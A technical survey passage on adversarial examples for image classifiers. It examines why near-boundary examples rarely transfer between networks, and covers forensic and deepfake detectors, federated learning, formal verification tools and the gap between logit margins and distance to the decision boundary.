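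The same measurements explain why minimum-distortion examples fail to transfer. The "slightly more" distortion that transfer requires is about 20% for the ordinary target and 38% for the defended one, so an attack that stops 2% past the boundary falls short of both. A gap of 0.32 between the two boundaries is small compared with a budget of 5 but large compared with an overshoot of 0.03. Attacks can therefore transfer often or fail to transfer between the same pair of networks, depending on where they stop.

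The 0.32 gap is an average of absolute differences, so the target's boundary could be farther away or nearer, and the average distance to it could be anything between 1.32 and 1.96. The 20% overshoot is what the average image would need if the target's boundary were always the farther one. Some images will need much more, and others will need none. The networks were also small, fully connected and trained on digits, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio of gap to distance in a large CNN. The distance of 1.64 is measured along a single gradient direction, whereas a true minimum-distortion attack would search for a closer point, where the gap could be different.

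Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that can find smaller changes. It searches only the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. Its examples transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method. The two methods also choose different directions, so the size of the change may not explain the whole gap.

### Why the transfer rate is not one half

The smallest changes in Szegedy and colleagues' split-data experiment transferred far less than half the time, and the transfer rate in image forensics can be close to zero. The absolute differences alone don't explain such low rates. If the target's boundary is nearer than the source's as often as it is farther, about half of the examples on the source's boundary should already be past the target's, giving a transfer rate close to 50% even with no overshoot.

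A selection effect probably accounts for much of the shortfall, although this is an inference from the geometry and no experiment described so far isolates it. A minimum-distortion attack picks, from a huge number of directions, one in which the source's boundary is unusually near. The boundary is near there partly because of something both models learned from the data and partly because of an accident of the source's own training. The target has accidents in other places, so its boundary will tend to be farther away than the source's along the chosen direction.

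A simplified case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that an attack can choose among n directions, and that the distances to the source and target boundaries in these directions are independent draws from the same distribution. The attack chooses the direction with the smallest source distance. With no overshoot, the example transfers only if the target's distance in that direction is smaller still, which makes it the smallest of n + 1 draws. The probability is 1/(n + 1), which is 50% for one direction, 10% for nine and 1% for 99.

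Real boundaries are far from independent, since both models learned the same task. The more the two sets of distances have in common, the weaker the effect and the closer the rate is to one half. But selection alone should still put the rate below one half, even if the target is no more robust than the source model.

Flat boundaries give the same result for a different reason. The source's normal is the shortest path to the source's boundary, but not to the target's if the two boundaries are rotated relative to each other. The distance to the target's boundary along that normal is then d_t / cos θ, which is longer than d_t. So even if d_t is smaller than d_s for exactly half of all images, fewer than half will satisfy the condition for transfer.

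Several findings fit this explanation. Demontis and colleagues compared weakly and strongly regularised versions of the same kinds of model. Regularisation is a training penalty that keeps a model's function smooth. Smaller changes could fool the weakly regularised source models, but the resulting examples transferred less well. An irregular boundary comes close to an image in more places, and other models are less likely to share them. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case in their slices around the anemone fish, where VGG-16's correct region contained a small hole of misclassified inputs that none of the other networks had. An adversarial example in such a hole is very close to the original photograph, and the target model may have no boundary nearby.

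Tramèr and colleagues also looked for sets of adversarial directions at right angles to one another, with changes of length up to 5. For a pair of fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 directions per image that fooled the source, of which 25 also fooled the target. For a pair of CNNs, the averages were 15 and 2. Even with changes this large, most of the directions that reached the source CNN's boundary did not reach the target's.

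Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the boundary around 100 images from CIFAR-10. For each image they found the direction in which the boundary was nearest, then the nearest at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. They also measured the distance in random directions between these. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and they take this as evidence against the idea that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples. Even without such protrusions, if the boundary is almost equally near in dozens of directions, small accidents of training are enough to decide which one the attack selects as the nearest, and a second network may well have a different nearest direction.

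### Networks that differ only in their random start

The selection effect is easiest to see between networks with the same design and training data. Each network starts training from different random weights, so their boundaries differ slightly. Because the source and target are trained the same way, neither should be more robust except by chance. If the choice of direction didn't matter, roughly half of the examples on the source's boundary would transfer.

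Katzir and Elovici ran this experiment for a different purpose, to find out whether an attacker could predict that a particular example would fool a particular target. They trained one CNN on MNIST as the source and 100 more as targets, changing only the initial weights. For each of 1,000 digits, they made 100 near-boundary examples with their own version of HopSkipJump. They tried all 100,000 examples on all 100 targets.

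In Katzir and Elovici's digit experiment, the average transfer rate was 8%. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, VGG-19, and 100 photographs, it was 36%. Both rates are below one half, as selection predicts, but they do not explain why the rate was so much higher for photographs. The digit experiment also used a single source model, and if that network was unusually easy to fool, its examples would transfer badly for that reason alone.

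How often an example transferred depended heavily on the original image. Transfer rates had an average standard deviation of 2 percentage points among examples made from the same digit, compared with 18 across all digit examples. For photographs, the figures were 19 and 45. A few images lay near the boundaries of many targets, but most digits produced examples that fooled few or no targets.

Retraining the source also changed which examples transferred. Katzir and Elovici trained a second VGG-19 source, attacked it with the same settings, and compared matching examples from the two sources on each target. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time, largely because so many examples from both sources fooled no target. Without those examples, agreement fell to 27%. They conclude that an attacker who knows the target's design and training data, but not its weights, cannot tell in advance whether a given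 example will work. This conclusion applies to examples at the boundary. The experiments did not test examples with a large overshoot, for which the exact position of the target's boundary should matter less.

In a final test they tried the digit examples on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The average transfer rate rose from 8% to 74%, even though a random forest has far less in common with the source than a retrained copy does. This is probably because d_t is very small. Demontis and colleagues also found that small L2 changes easily fool random forests. When they examined the trees, they found one that separated 8s from 9s by whether a certain pixel's brightness was above 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Almost any change to such a pixel crosses the boundary. A near-boundary example can therefore transfer very well if the target's boundary is even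 closer.

Other researchers have compared training runs without attacking the networks, and their results can seem to conflict. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew the decision regions of many networks. Changing the architecture visibly changed the boundaries, but repeated runs of one architecture gave very similar pictures, particularly for wide networks, which have many units per layer. The exception was networks with barely enough capacity to fit their training data, whose decision regions were broken into many small pieces that differed from run to run.

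Two models' boundaries can look alike in a picture and still be too far apart for a minimum-distortion attack to transfer. One common way to compare two training runs is to count how often they label the same input differently, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the variability of a boundary this way. Two networks can disagree only on inputs that lie between their boundaries, as *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates with a pair of equally accurate models. Few ordinary images lie in that narrow region, so the count can be low even if the region is many times wider than an attack's overshoot. A minimum-distortion attack moves an image just past the source model's boundary, so if the target's boundary is farther away, the image lands between the two and the attack fails to transfer.

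*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks trained from different random starts usually have very similar boundaries, but still finds adversarial examples that fail on a group of identically trained networks. It proposes sorting adversarial examples by their effect on such a group. If the change to the input has little effect on the group's output, the attack probably relied on a weakness of one network rather than on features that all the networks use.

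Robustness can vary a great deal between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares the certified robustness of ten networks that differed only in their random seed. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change up to a given size alters the label. It had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across the ten networks, and the best and worst were 83 points apart. The study cites earlier work in which the accuracy of 50 photograph classifiers varied by only half a point. The distances to the boundary need not differ as much as certified robustness does, because if many images have distances close to the size limit, a small shift in the boundary moves them all past the limit at once. Paiton and colleagues measured distances directly and found consistent trends across random seeds.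 Those trends describe average distance and curvature, and two networks with the same average distance to the boundary can be closest to it in different directions.

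## Experiments in which near-boundary examples failed to transfer

Some of the clearest failures of transfer come from image forensics. In 2018, Barni and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer readily between forensic CNNs, as most work at the time suggested they do in object recognition.

### Detectors of edited images

The networks were trained for two yes-or-no tasks. One was to detect median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 5×5 block around it, and the other was to detect whether a picture had been shrunk to 0.8 of its size. The networks worked on grey-scale patches 128 pixels square and classified at least 96% of them correctly before any attack.

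The source and target could differ in their training images, their architecture or both. The images came from either RAISE, a set of uncompressed photographs from three cameras, or VISION, a set of high-quality JPEG photographs from phones and tablets. The deeper of the two architectures has nine convolutional layers, and the shallower has three, the first of which responds only to fine detail. The source always had the shallower architecture.

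The main attack was the iterative gradient sign method in the two versions described earlier, one with a coarse grid of strengths (increments of 0.01 of the brightness range) and one with a fine grid (0.001). The researchers also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which finds the few pixels that matter most to the network, changes those by a fixed amount, and stops once it succeeds. They attacked 500 images in each test. These are the transfer rates without rounding to whole grey levels, with JSMA at the larger of its two settings, a tenth of the brightness range per change:

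| Task | Difference between source and target | Coarse grid | Fine grid | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Training images (RAISE to VISION) | 69.2% | 4.9% | 78.2% |
| Resizing | Training images (VISION to RAISE) | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Resizing | Architecture | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Resizing | Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Median filter | Training images (RAISE to VISION) | 84.5% | 4% | 1.2% |
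| Median filter | Training images (VISION to RAISE) | 94.2% | 7% | 1.0% |
| Median filter | Architecture | 82.5% | 18.1% | 1.0% |
| Median filter | Both | 79.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Every one of these attacks fooled its source at least 99% of the time.

### A natural experiment on overshoot

Barni and colleagues used two grids that differ only in how close to the boundary the attack can stop, so comparing them is nearly a test of overshoot, although that was not the study's aim. In the five pairs where examples from the coarse search transferred well, at rates of 69% to 94%, examples from the fine search transferred at rates of 0.8% to 18%.

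In the resizing test from RAISE to VISION, the coarse attack changed pixels by about 2.55 grey levels (a PSNR of 40 dB) and the fine one by about 0.27 (58 dB). If both attacks moved the images in similar directions, the target's boundary lay between those two distances for roughly two-thirds of the images. JSMA's transfer rate on this pair also fell, from 78% to 11%, when the researchers cut the size of each pixel change from a tenth of the brightness range to a hundredth.

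The coarse attack also changes the image more, and a larger change could fool a detector even if it weren't computed from the source model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that large budgets can inflate transfer rates through general distortion, so its main test limits changes to 4 grey levels. The coarse attack stays below that limit, but forensic detectors rely on faint traces, and a couple of grey levels of noise might hide the smoothness that a median filter leaves behind. Barni and colleagues report no control with random noise of the same size, so distortion alone could explain why the coarse attack transferred in all four median-filtering pairs.

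General distortion does not explain the resizing results well. The coarse attack changed the images equally in both directions, but only 0.2% of its examples transferred from the source trained on VISION to the target trained on RAISE. A change of 2.55 grey levels is evidently not enough by itself to fool the RAISE detector.

The total size of the change doesn't predict transfer very well either. On median filtering from RAISE to VISION, JSMA's root-mean-square change was about three times that of the fine gradient attack, but it transferred less often (1.2% against 4%). Barni and colleagues suggest that JSMA overfits to the source network because it alters only the pixels that network is most sensitive to.

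### Why one direction works and the other does not

The asymmetry for resizing, 69% one way and 0.2% the other, is too large to be explained by a small gap between parallel boundaries. The fine search fooled each detector with changes of about 0.27 grey levels, so each had a boundary at most about that far away in its own attack direction. The coarse attack on the VISION detector moved images more than nine times as far and still almost never crossed the RAISE detector's boundary. If the boundaries were flat and the RAISE detector's was about as near on these images as on its own, less than a ninth of the movement can have been towards that boundary. A large overshoot can therefore fail to transfer when the two boundaries are oriented very differently.

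The two directions probably also involved different test images, since the RAISE detector's accuracy before the attack was 97.6% in one direction and 99.6% in the other. Differences between the photographs may explain some of the asymmetry.

Barni and colleagues suspect that the training images influence which features a detector learns, but they leave the question for later work. The VISION detector may have learned to use traces of JPEG compression, which are absent from RAISE, but this is conjecture. Asymmetric transfer is also common in newer detectors. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) tested attacks made against each of two detectors of AI-generated images on the other detector. One recognised 16.8% of the fakes and the other 47.8%.

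### Changing only the classes

Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, kept the architecture and training images fixed and changed only the classes a forensic network could output. One version had two classes, "unaltered" and "manipulated". A second had a separate class for each of three operations (added noise, blurring and median filtering). A third split each operation by its settings, for 16 classes in all. Zhao and Stamm trained all three versions of six architectures, which gives 36 ordered pairs of source and target that differ only in their classes.

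One experiment used the iterative gradient sign method on 6,000 manipulated patches per network to try to make each one pass as unaltered. The attack's average success rate on the source was 87% to 98%, depending on the version, but its success rate on the targets was 0% in all 36 pairs. A second attack, which trains a generator network to imitate the statistics of unaltered images, had an average success rate of 4.5% to 26% on the targets and reached 53.5% in its best pair.

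Zhao and Stamm conclude that redefining the classes is enough to block most attacks. The zeros in their results are weak evidence about distance from the boundary, because the examples may have been well past the source model's boundary. The gradient attack ran for 100 steps, with no mention of stopping at the first error, and the paper gives no distortion or margin for the results.

The experiment also lacks a control, because the researchers trained every network from scratch but did not test a second copy with the same classes. Katzir and Elovici showed with digits that retraining alone can break transfer, so some of the failure may be unrelated to the classes. Success was also harder to achieve on the targets with more classes. For example, an attacked image that moves from "median filter" to "blurring" has crossed a boundary, but Zhao and Stamm count it as a failure because the network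 still classifies it as edited.

### The same failure in object recognition

Near-boundary examples transfer just as badly between object recognisers. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, trained ten copies of a network from different random starts, attacked each one and tried the results on the other nine. They counted only images that both networks originally classified correctly. For ResNet18, a CNN with 18 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, a standard training method), the results were:

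| Attack | Average L2 distortion | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% |
| PGD, fixed budget | 1.41 | 89.9% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random point near the image and takes repeated gradient steps, here keeping every pixel within 8 grey levels of its original value. κ is the margin setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

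The pattern held across three architectures, two sets of photographs and two training methods. PGD's examples transferred between 49% and 98% of the time, DeepFool's between 1.5% and 16%, and those from Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 between 1.4% and 7%. Ravikumar and colleagues explain that the two minimum-distortion attacks find low-confidence examples tailored to one network. They dropped DeepFool from the rest of the study because making its examples more confident would defeat the attack's purpose.

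PGD differs from DeepFool in both direction and distance, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of direction and distance. The two Carlini and Wagner rows are closer to a controlled test because only κ changes, although a longer search may also change the direction.

Ravikumar and colleagues also trained copies of ResNet18 with Adam, another common training method. On these networks, raising κ from 0 to 30 lengthened the average change only from 0.14 to 0.27, and the transfer rate reached 25%. The same logit margin corresponds to a much shorter distance on these networks, and transfer seems to vary with that distance.

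Transfer between SGD-trained and Adam-trained networks supports the same conclusion. With κ = 30, examples made on SGD networks fooled Adam networks 88% of the time, but only 15% transferred in the opposite direction. Most of this asymmetry disappeared with PGD, which had the same perturbation budget on both kinds of network. Its examples transferred 92% of the time in one direction and 95% in the other.

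*TREND* also concludes that a network's random start has no significant effect on transfer, because the transfer rate varied little between pairs of networks that differed only in their random start. But that rate was only 4%, so retraining a network from a new random start reliably breaks most near-boundary examples.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work rarely repeats this comparison. Transfer studies mostly give every attack the same budget, while minimum-distortion attacks are now used to measure the robustness of one network at a time, as in the attack combinations of Scionis and colleagues.

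The nearest recent equivalent is *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, which compares two attacks on 60 detectors, with changes to the image limited to 8 grey levels in both. One was AutoAttack, a standard set of methods that in this study included Croce and Hein's minimum-distortion attack and two fixed-budget ones. The other was a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that aims for a logit margin of 1 and tries to keep it when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. Both fooled the detectors they were crafted on more than 99% of the time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and the variant 19.5%.

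The attack with a modest target margin did better, which counts somewhat against the view that only depth past the boundary matters. The random transformations may explain the difference, because an example that still fools a network after small rotations and shifts probably depends less on the exact position of that network's boundary. Both rates are also low for attacks with a budget of 8 grey levels.

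Transfer rates varied widely around these averages from pair to pair. Among pairs matched on their other characteristics, sharing the same underlying network raised AutoAttack's transfer rate by 22 percentage points. For the Carlini and Wagner variant, shared pretraining (the general training a network receives before its final task) had the largest effect, adding 21 points. The average success rate rises to 64% if an attack on an image counts as successful when any example from a pool of dissimilar sources fools the detector.

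The perturbation budget also affects transfer between retrained copies of a network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds that small budgets produce many examples specific to one copy, and larger budgets produce far fewer.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports a counterexample outside images, in programs that look for intrusions in network traffic. DeepFool was among the three attacks that transferred best. HopSkipJump's examples transferred 53% of the time and Carlini and Wagner's L2 examples 47%. Such rates could occur if the targets' boundaries lie unusually close to the data, as with Katzir and Elovici's random forests, but the study does not test that explanation.

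### Models that drift apart during training

In federated learning, many participants train copies of one model on their own private data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies into a new shared model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) considers a participant who makes adversarial examples on their own copy and uses them against someone else's.

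Their analysis starts from the assumption that a model's loss cannot change abruptly as its weights change. If w_A and w_V are the weights of the attacker's and the victim's models, the losses on an adversarial example x′ satisfy

|ℓ(w_A, x′) − ℓ(w_V, x′)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

where ι is a constant. Two models with similar weights must therefore respond similarly to the same example. Xiong and colleagues then bound the distance between the weights in terms of the difference between the two participants' data.

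The same reasoning works for logit margins. Suppose an example has a margin of m on the source, and the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between the weights. The example is certain to transfer if ‖w_A − w_V‖ is less than m/L. An example at the boundary has a margin close to zero, so this bound guarantees transfer only to a nearly identical model. Transfer to a more distant model may still succeed.

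In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, attacks succeeded much less often as the distance between the two models' weights grew. The gap between the models' losses also widened as the participants' data became less alike, with rank correlations of a little over 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets.

All these attacks used a fixed budget of 8 grey levels, so they do not test near-boundary examples. Without a defence, they reduced accuracy to below 1% in every setting in the main results, even when participants had very different data. That is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in success, unless the fall comes mainly from pairs of models that were unusually far apart.

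The result also may not hold for networks trained separately. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the outputs, so two networks can have weights that are far apart and still have identical decision boundaries. This is mostly not a problem for federated copies, because each round starts from the same shared model.

### Are forensic detectors different?

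Barni and colleagues contrasted their results with the usual findings in object recognition and left open why they differed. Much of the difference disappears when similar attacks are compared. The fine-grid attack on forensic detectors transferred between 0% and 18% of the time, and DeepFool on *TREND*'s object recognisers between 1.5% and 16%. For median filtering, the coarse-grid attack transferred about as well as PGD did on photographs. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but near-boundary examples clearly fail to transfer in both fields.

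Distance to the boundary doesn't distinguish forensic networks from other networks either. Their boundaries were within about 0.27 grey levels of the images, and Carlini and Wagner also fooled Inception v3 with changes of about 0.16 grey levels.

The resizing results are harder to explain, since even the coarse attack failed in three of four pairs. Barni and colleagues suggest that median filtering with a large window is easy to detect, so different networks learn similar features, whereas resizing is harder to detect. Resizing may also leave several faint traces, each sufficient for detection, so two accurate networks could rely on different traces. An attack that hides the trace one network uses would then not fool the other. Both explanations are conjectures, and none of these experiments measured which traces the networks used.

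Results on newer detectors suggest that transfer depends more on shared components than on whether the task is forensic. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images with changes of up to 16 grey levels. Attacks transferred at least 77.6% of the time between detectors built on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. Attacks made on two other detectors transferred at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) also reports strong transfer between detectors that check how well an image-compressing network can rebuild a picture, even when the detectors use different networks. Object recognisers often have similar training data and pretraining, which may partly explain why attacks seem to transfer better between them.

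Weak transfer also occurs in a two-class task outside forensics. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested eight classifiers that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained a substitute network on each classifier's outputs and attacked the substitute with a budget of 16 grey levels. The resulting examples cut the accuracy of six classifiers to between 50% and 60%, while the other two stayed at 99% or above. One of those two, an image transformer called CaiT, made no errors on the transferred examples. A direct attack with the same budget, which used only CaiT's yes-or-no outputs, cut its accuracy to 49%.

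## Why distance from a CNN's boundary is hard to measure and control

Whether an adversarial example transfers depends on its depth, which is how far it lies past the nearest point of the source model's boundary. Depth is hard to measure for a CNN, so the experiments so far report distortion, logit margins or step sizes instead. An attacker who wants examples to transfer could try to increase their depth without measuring it, but this is also hard to do reliably.

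### Attacks give upper bounds, proofs give lower ones

Measuring an adversarial example's depth means finding the smallest change that takes the image back out of the wrong class. This is the same problem as finding the minimum distortion, except that the latter starts from the original photograph and seeks the smallest change that makes the label wrong.

An attack can only give an upper bound on this distance, because it may miss a closer point. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every image within some radius, which Carlini and Wagner describe as substantially more difficult in practice. An attacker who wants a deep example needs a lower bound, because an example known to be at most 0.3 deep might be only 0.01 deep.

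Finding the closest misclassified image is a non-convex problem. In a convex problem, a point that no small change can improve is the best point overall, so a search that keeps making small improvements will find it. But the misclassified images around a photograph form an irregular region, possibly in several pieces, so an attack can settle on the closest point of one piece while another piece lies closer in a different direction.

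Most CNNs are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative, the network would be linear and the distance to the boundary easy to calculate. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. The small digit classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked has at least 50,000 ReLUs.

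### Why no fast method works for every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input with a given property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is quick to check, here by running the network once, but a method that is fast in every case, which nobody has found, would also give fast solutions to a large family of hard problems.

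Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all the clauses at once. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

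y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which takes one ReLU. The result is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. With n clauses, the sum of the y values reaches n only if the inputs satisfy the whole formula.

The inputs must also be constrained to 0 or 1, since a real image can contain any brightness in between. The construction Katz and colleagues give for this also allows values such as 0.5, but this is easy to fix. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) can serve as a penalty because it is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between them.

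The construction also applies to decision boundaries. Suppose the right class has a constant logit of n, and the wrong class has a logit equal to the sum of the y values minus all the penalties. The two logits can be equal only at an input that satisfies the formula. Every valid image is within an L-infinity distance of 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image, so the boundary is within 0.5 of the grey image exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to measure distance to the boundary in every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

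This result applies to the worst case. Networks are not trained to encode logic puzzles, and exact methods can succeed on easier networks.

### What exact solvers can do

Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows mismatched values for a ReLU's input and output, corrects them later, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They used it to prove properties of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs but only five inputs.

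Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the same solver to find minimum distortions. They took the distortion found by Carlini and Wagner's attack as the upper bound and zero as the lower bound. They then used the solver to check whether any adversarial example existed within a radius between the two. If one did, they lowered the upper bound, and if not, they raised the lower bound, repeating this until the bounds were 0.001 apart.

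The network had three layers of 24 hidden units and classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly. The researchers took ten digits and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine others. Under the L-infinity norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches. In those 38, the exact minimum change was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. Gradient descent found the exact solution when the researchers first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps did not help much. So even on a tiny network, a strong attack can stop at the wrong part of the boundary without its output showing that a closer point exists.

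Verification has improved a lot since then. A program called alpha-beta-CROWN won the annual competition for verification tools in both 2025 and 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The number of ranked tools grew from seven to thirteen. Two developers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 queries, while the winner solved 3,164.

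Alpha-beta-CROWN starts by computing limits on the value of every unit that hold for all images within the radius. If a ReLU's input stays on one side of zero within these limits, that ReLU is linear and doesn't need to be split into cases. For each of the others, the program encloses the possible outputs between straight lines. If the right class must still score highest under these loose limits, the program has proved that no image within the radius is misclassified. Otherwise it splits one of the remaining ReLUs into its two cases, which tightens the limits, and checks again.

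These are the best results on some of the 2026 image classifiers:

| Networks | Weights | Queries solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Six CNNs trained to be easy to verify | not stated | 38 of 60 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of those queries let only one or a few pixels change. The last row covers only queries chosen to be hard, but alpha-beta-CROWN also left 2,994 of the full set of 60,000 queries on the six CNNs undecided, including 14% of the queries on one network. It had 1,000 seconds per query, and the radii were at most 8 grey levels.

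The CIFAR-100 queries suggest that proving robustness is much harder than finding counterexamples. The winner and a deliberately minimal tool each found 33 counterexamples, but the winner also proved robustness in 127 cases, while the minimal tool proved it in none. The comparison puts the minimal tool at a disadvantage, however, because that tool relies on simple bounds, and the winner's team, which proposed these queries, had left out the images that such bounds could settle.

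Each query determines only whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed radius. Measuring the distance means repeating the query at different radii, and narrowing a range of 8 grey levels to 0.01 by repeated halving takes ten queries. The last few are likely to be the slowest, because close to the true distance it is hard either to find an adversarial example or to prove that none exists. Well below that distance, loose bounds are enough for a proof, and well above it, an attack soon finds an example.

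Computers round their arithmetic, and two programs can add the same numbers in a different order, so they can compute slightly different logits from the same network. Ladner and colleagues warn that this difference can change the class of a counterexample near the boundary. The 2026 rules therefore give full points to counterexamples whose outputs miss the requirement by at most 0.0001, but do not count them as evidence against a tool that claims a proof. An example with almost no overshoot might fail even on an exact copy of its source model running on different software.

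### A logit margin is not a distance

The logit margin is much easier to obtain, since it takes one run of the network. To turn it into a distance, we also need to know how fast it changes. Let m be the logit margin at an adversarial example and ∇m its gradient with respect to the pixels. The shortest way to bring the margin down to zero is to move against the gradient, so the L2 distance to the boundary is approximately

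m / ‖∇m‖₂

For the L-infinity norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values in ∇m, because every pixel can move by the full amount at once.

Suppose two networks misclassify an image with the same margin of 10. If the gradient has length 5 on one and 50 on the other, the estimated distances to the boundary are 2 and 0.2, a tenfold difference.

Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't change the labels or the boundary. On the two-pixel classifier, moving the image by 1.0 gave a margin of 2 and a depth of 0.4. With the logits multiplied by ten, the margin would be 20, but the depth would still be 0.4.

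Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner tested. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, here 100, and uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way. The defender leaves out the division when the second network is in use. Because that network learned to compensate for the division, its logits are then far too large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, about 80 times the 5.8 for an ordinary network. The boundary moved much less. For randomly chosen target classes, the average L2 change that their attack needed less than doubled, rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

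Dividing the margin by the size of its gradient corrects for scale, but the estimate is exact only while the network stays linear. Suppose the margin is 10 and falls by 5 for each unit of distance, so the estimate is 2. If a ReLU switches after one unit and the margin then falls by 25 per unit, the boundary is 1.2 away. If the margin instead falls by 1 per unit, the boundary in that direction is 6 away. The estimate can still be useful over short distances, because the target class's logit rises almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner's tests found a correlation above 0.9.

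With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose that class trails the top logit by 10 and gains 5 per unit of distance, so its boundary is 2 units away. A third class that trails by 12 but gains 60 per unit has a boundary only 0.2 units away. A margin that compares only the top two logits misses this nearer boundary.

A guarantee requires a limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere nearby. If moving an image by a distance r never changes the margin by more than L × r, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. The margin has to fall from m to zero before the image reaches the boundary, so

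distance to the boundary ≥ m / L

This is a true lower bound, but finding a small valid L is hard. The usual shortcut is to work out the most that each layer can stretch a change and multiply the results. If ten layers can each double a change, L is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a margin of 10 guarantees a distance of only about 0.01. The real distance may be hundreds of times greater, because the network stretches a change by the full 1,024 only if the change enters every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. The smallest valid L would give a better bound, but computing it for a ReLU network requires searching the same combinations of active and inactive ReLUs as before.

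### More distortion need not mean more depth

An attacker who cannot measure depth might simply keep changing the image and hope that it moves deeper. Distortion does limit depth. If the original image is a distance d from the boundary and the attack has moved it by ‖δ‖, the straight line between the two images crosses the boundary at least d from the original. The crossing point is then at most ‖δ‖ − d from the adversarial example, so

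depth ≤ ‖δ‖ − d

There is no corresponding lower limit, since an image can travel a long way without getting any deeper.

One reason is that most directions run almost parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a random step in n dimensions moves the image towards or away from it by only about 1/√n of the step's length. An Inception v3 input image has 268,203 values, so this fraction is about 1/518. Adding random noise to an adversarial example therefore increases the distortion considerably but barely changes the depth, and is as likely to reduce the depth as to increase it.

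The boundary can also fold, so that the wrong region ends. A single extra ReLU is enough to do this to the two-pixel classifier. In the original version, the margin after moving a distance s was 5s − 3, and the wrong region had no far side. Suppose that the new margin is

m = 5s − 3 − 10 · max(0, s − 0.75)

The extra ReLU does nothing until the image has moved 0.75. After that, the margin falls as fast as it rose before.

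| Distance moved | Logit margin | Depth | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.612 | 0.06 | 0.012 | Wrong |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Wrong |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Wrong |
| 1.00 | −0.50 | – | Right |

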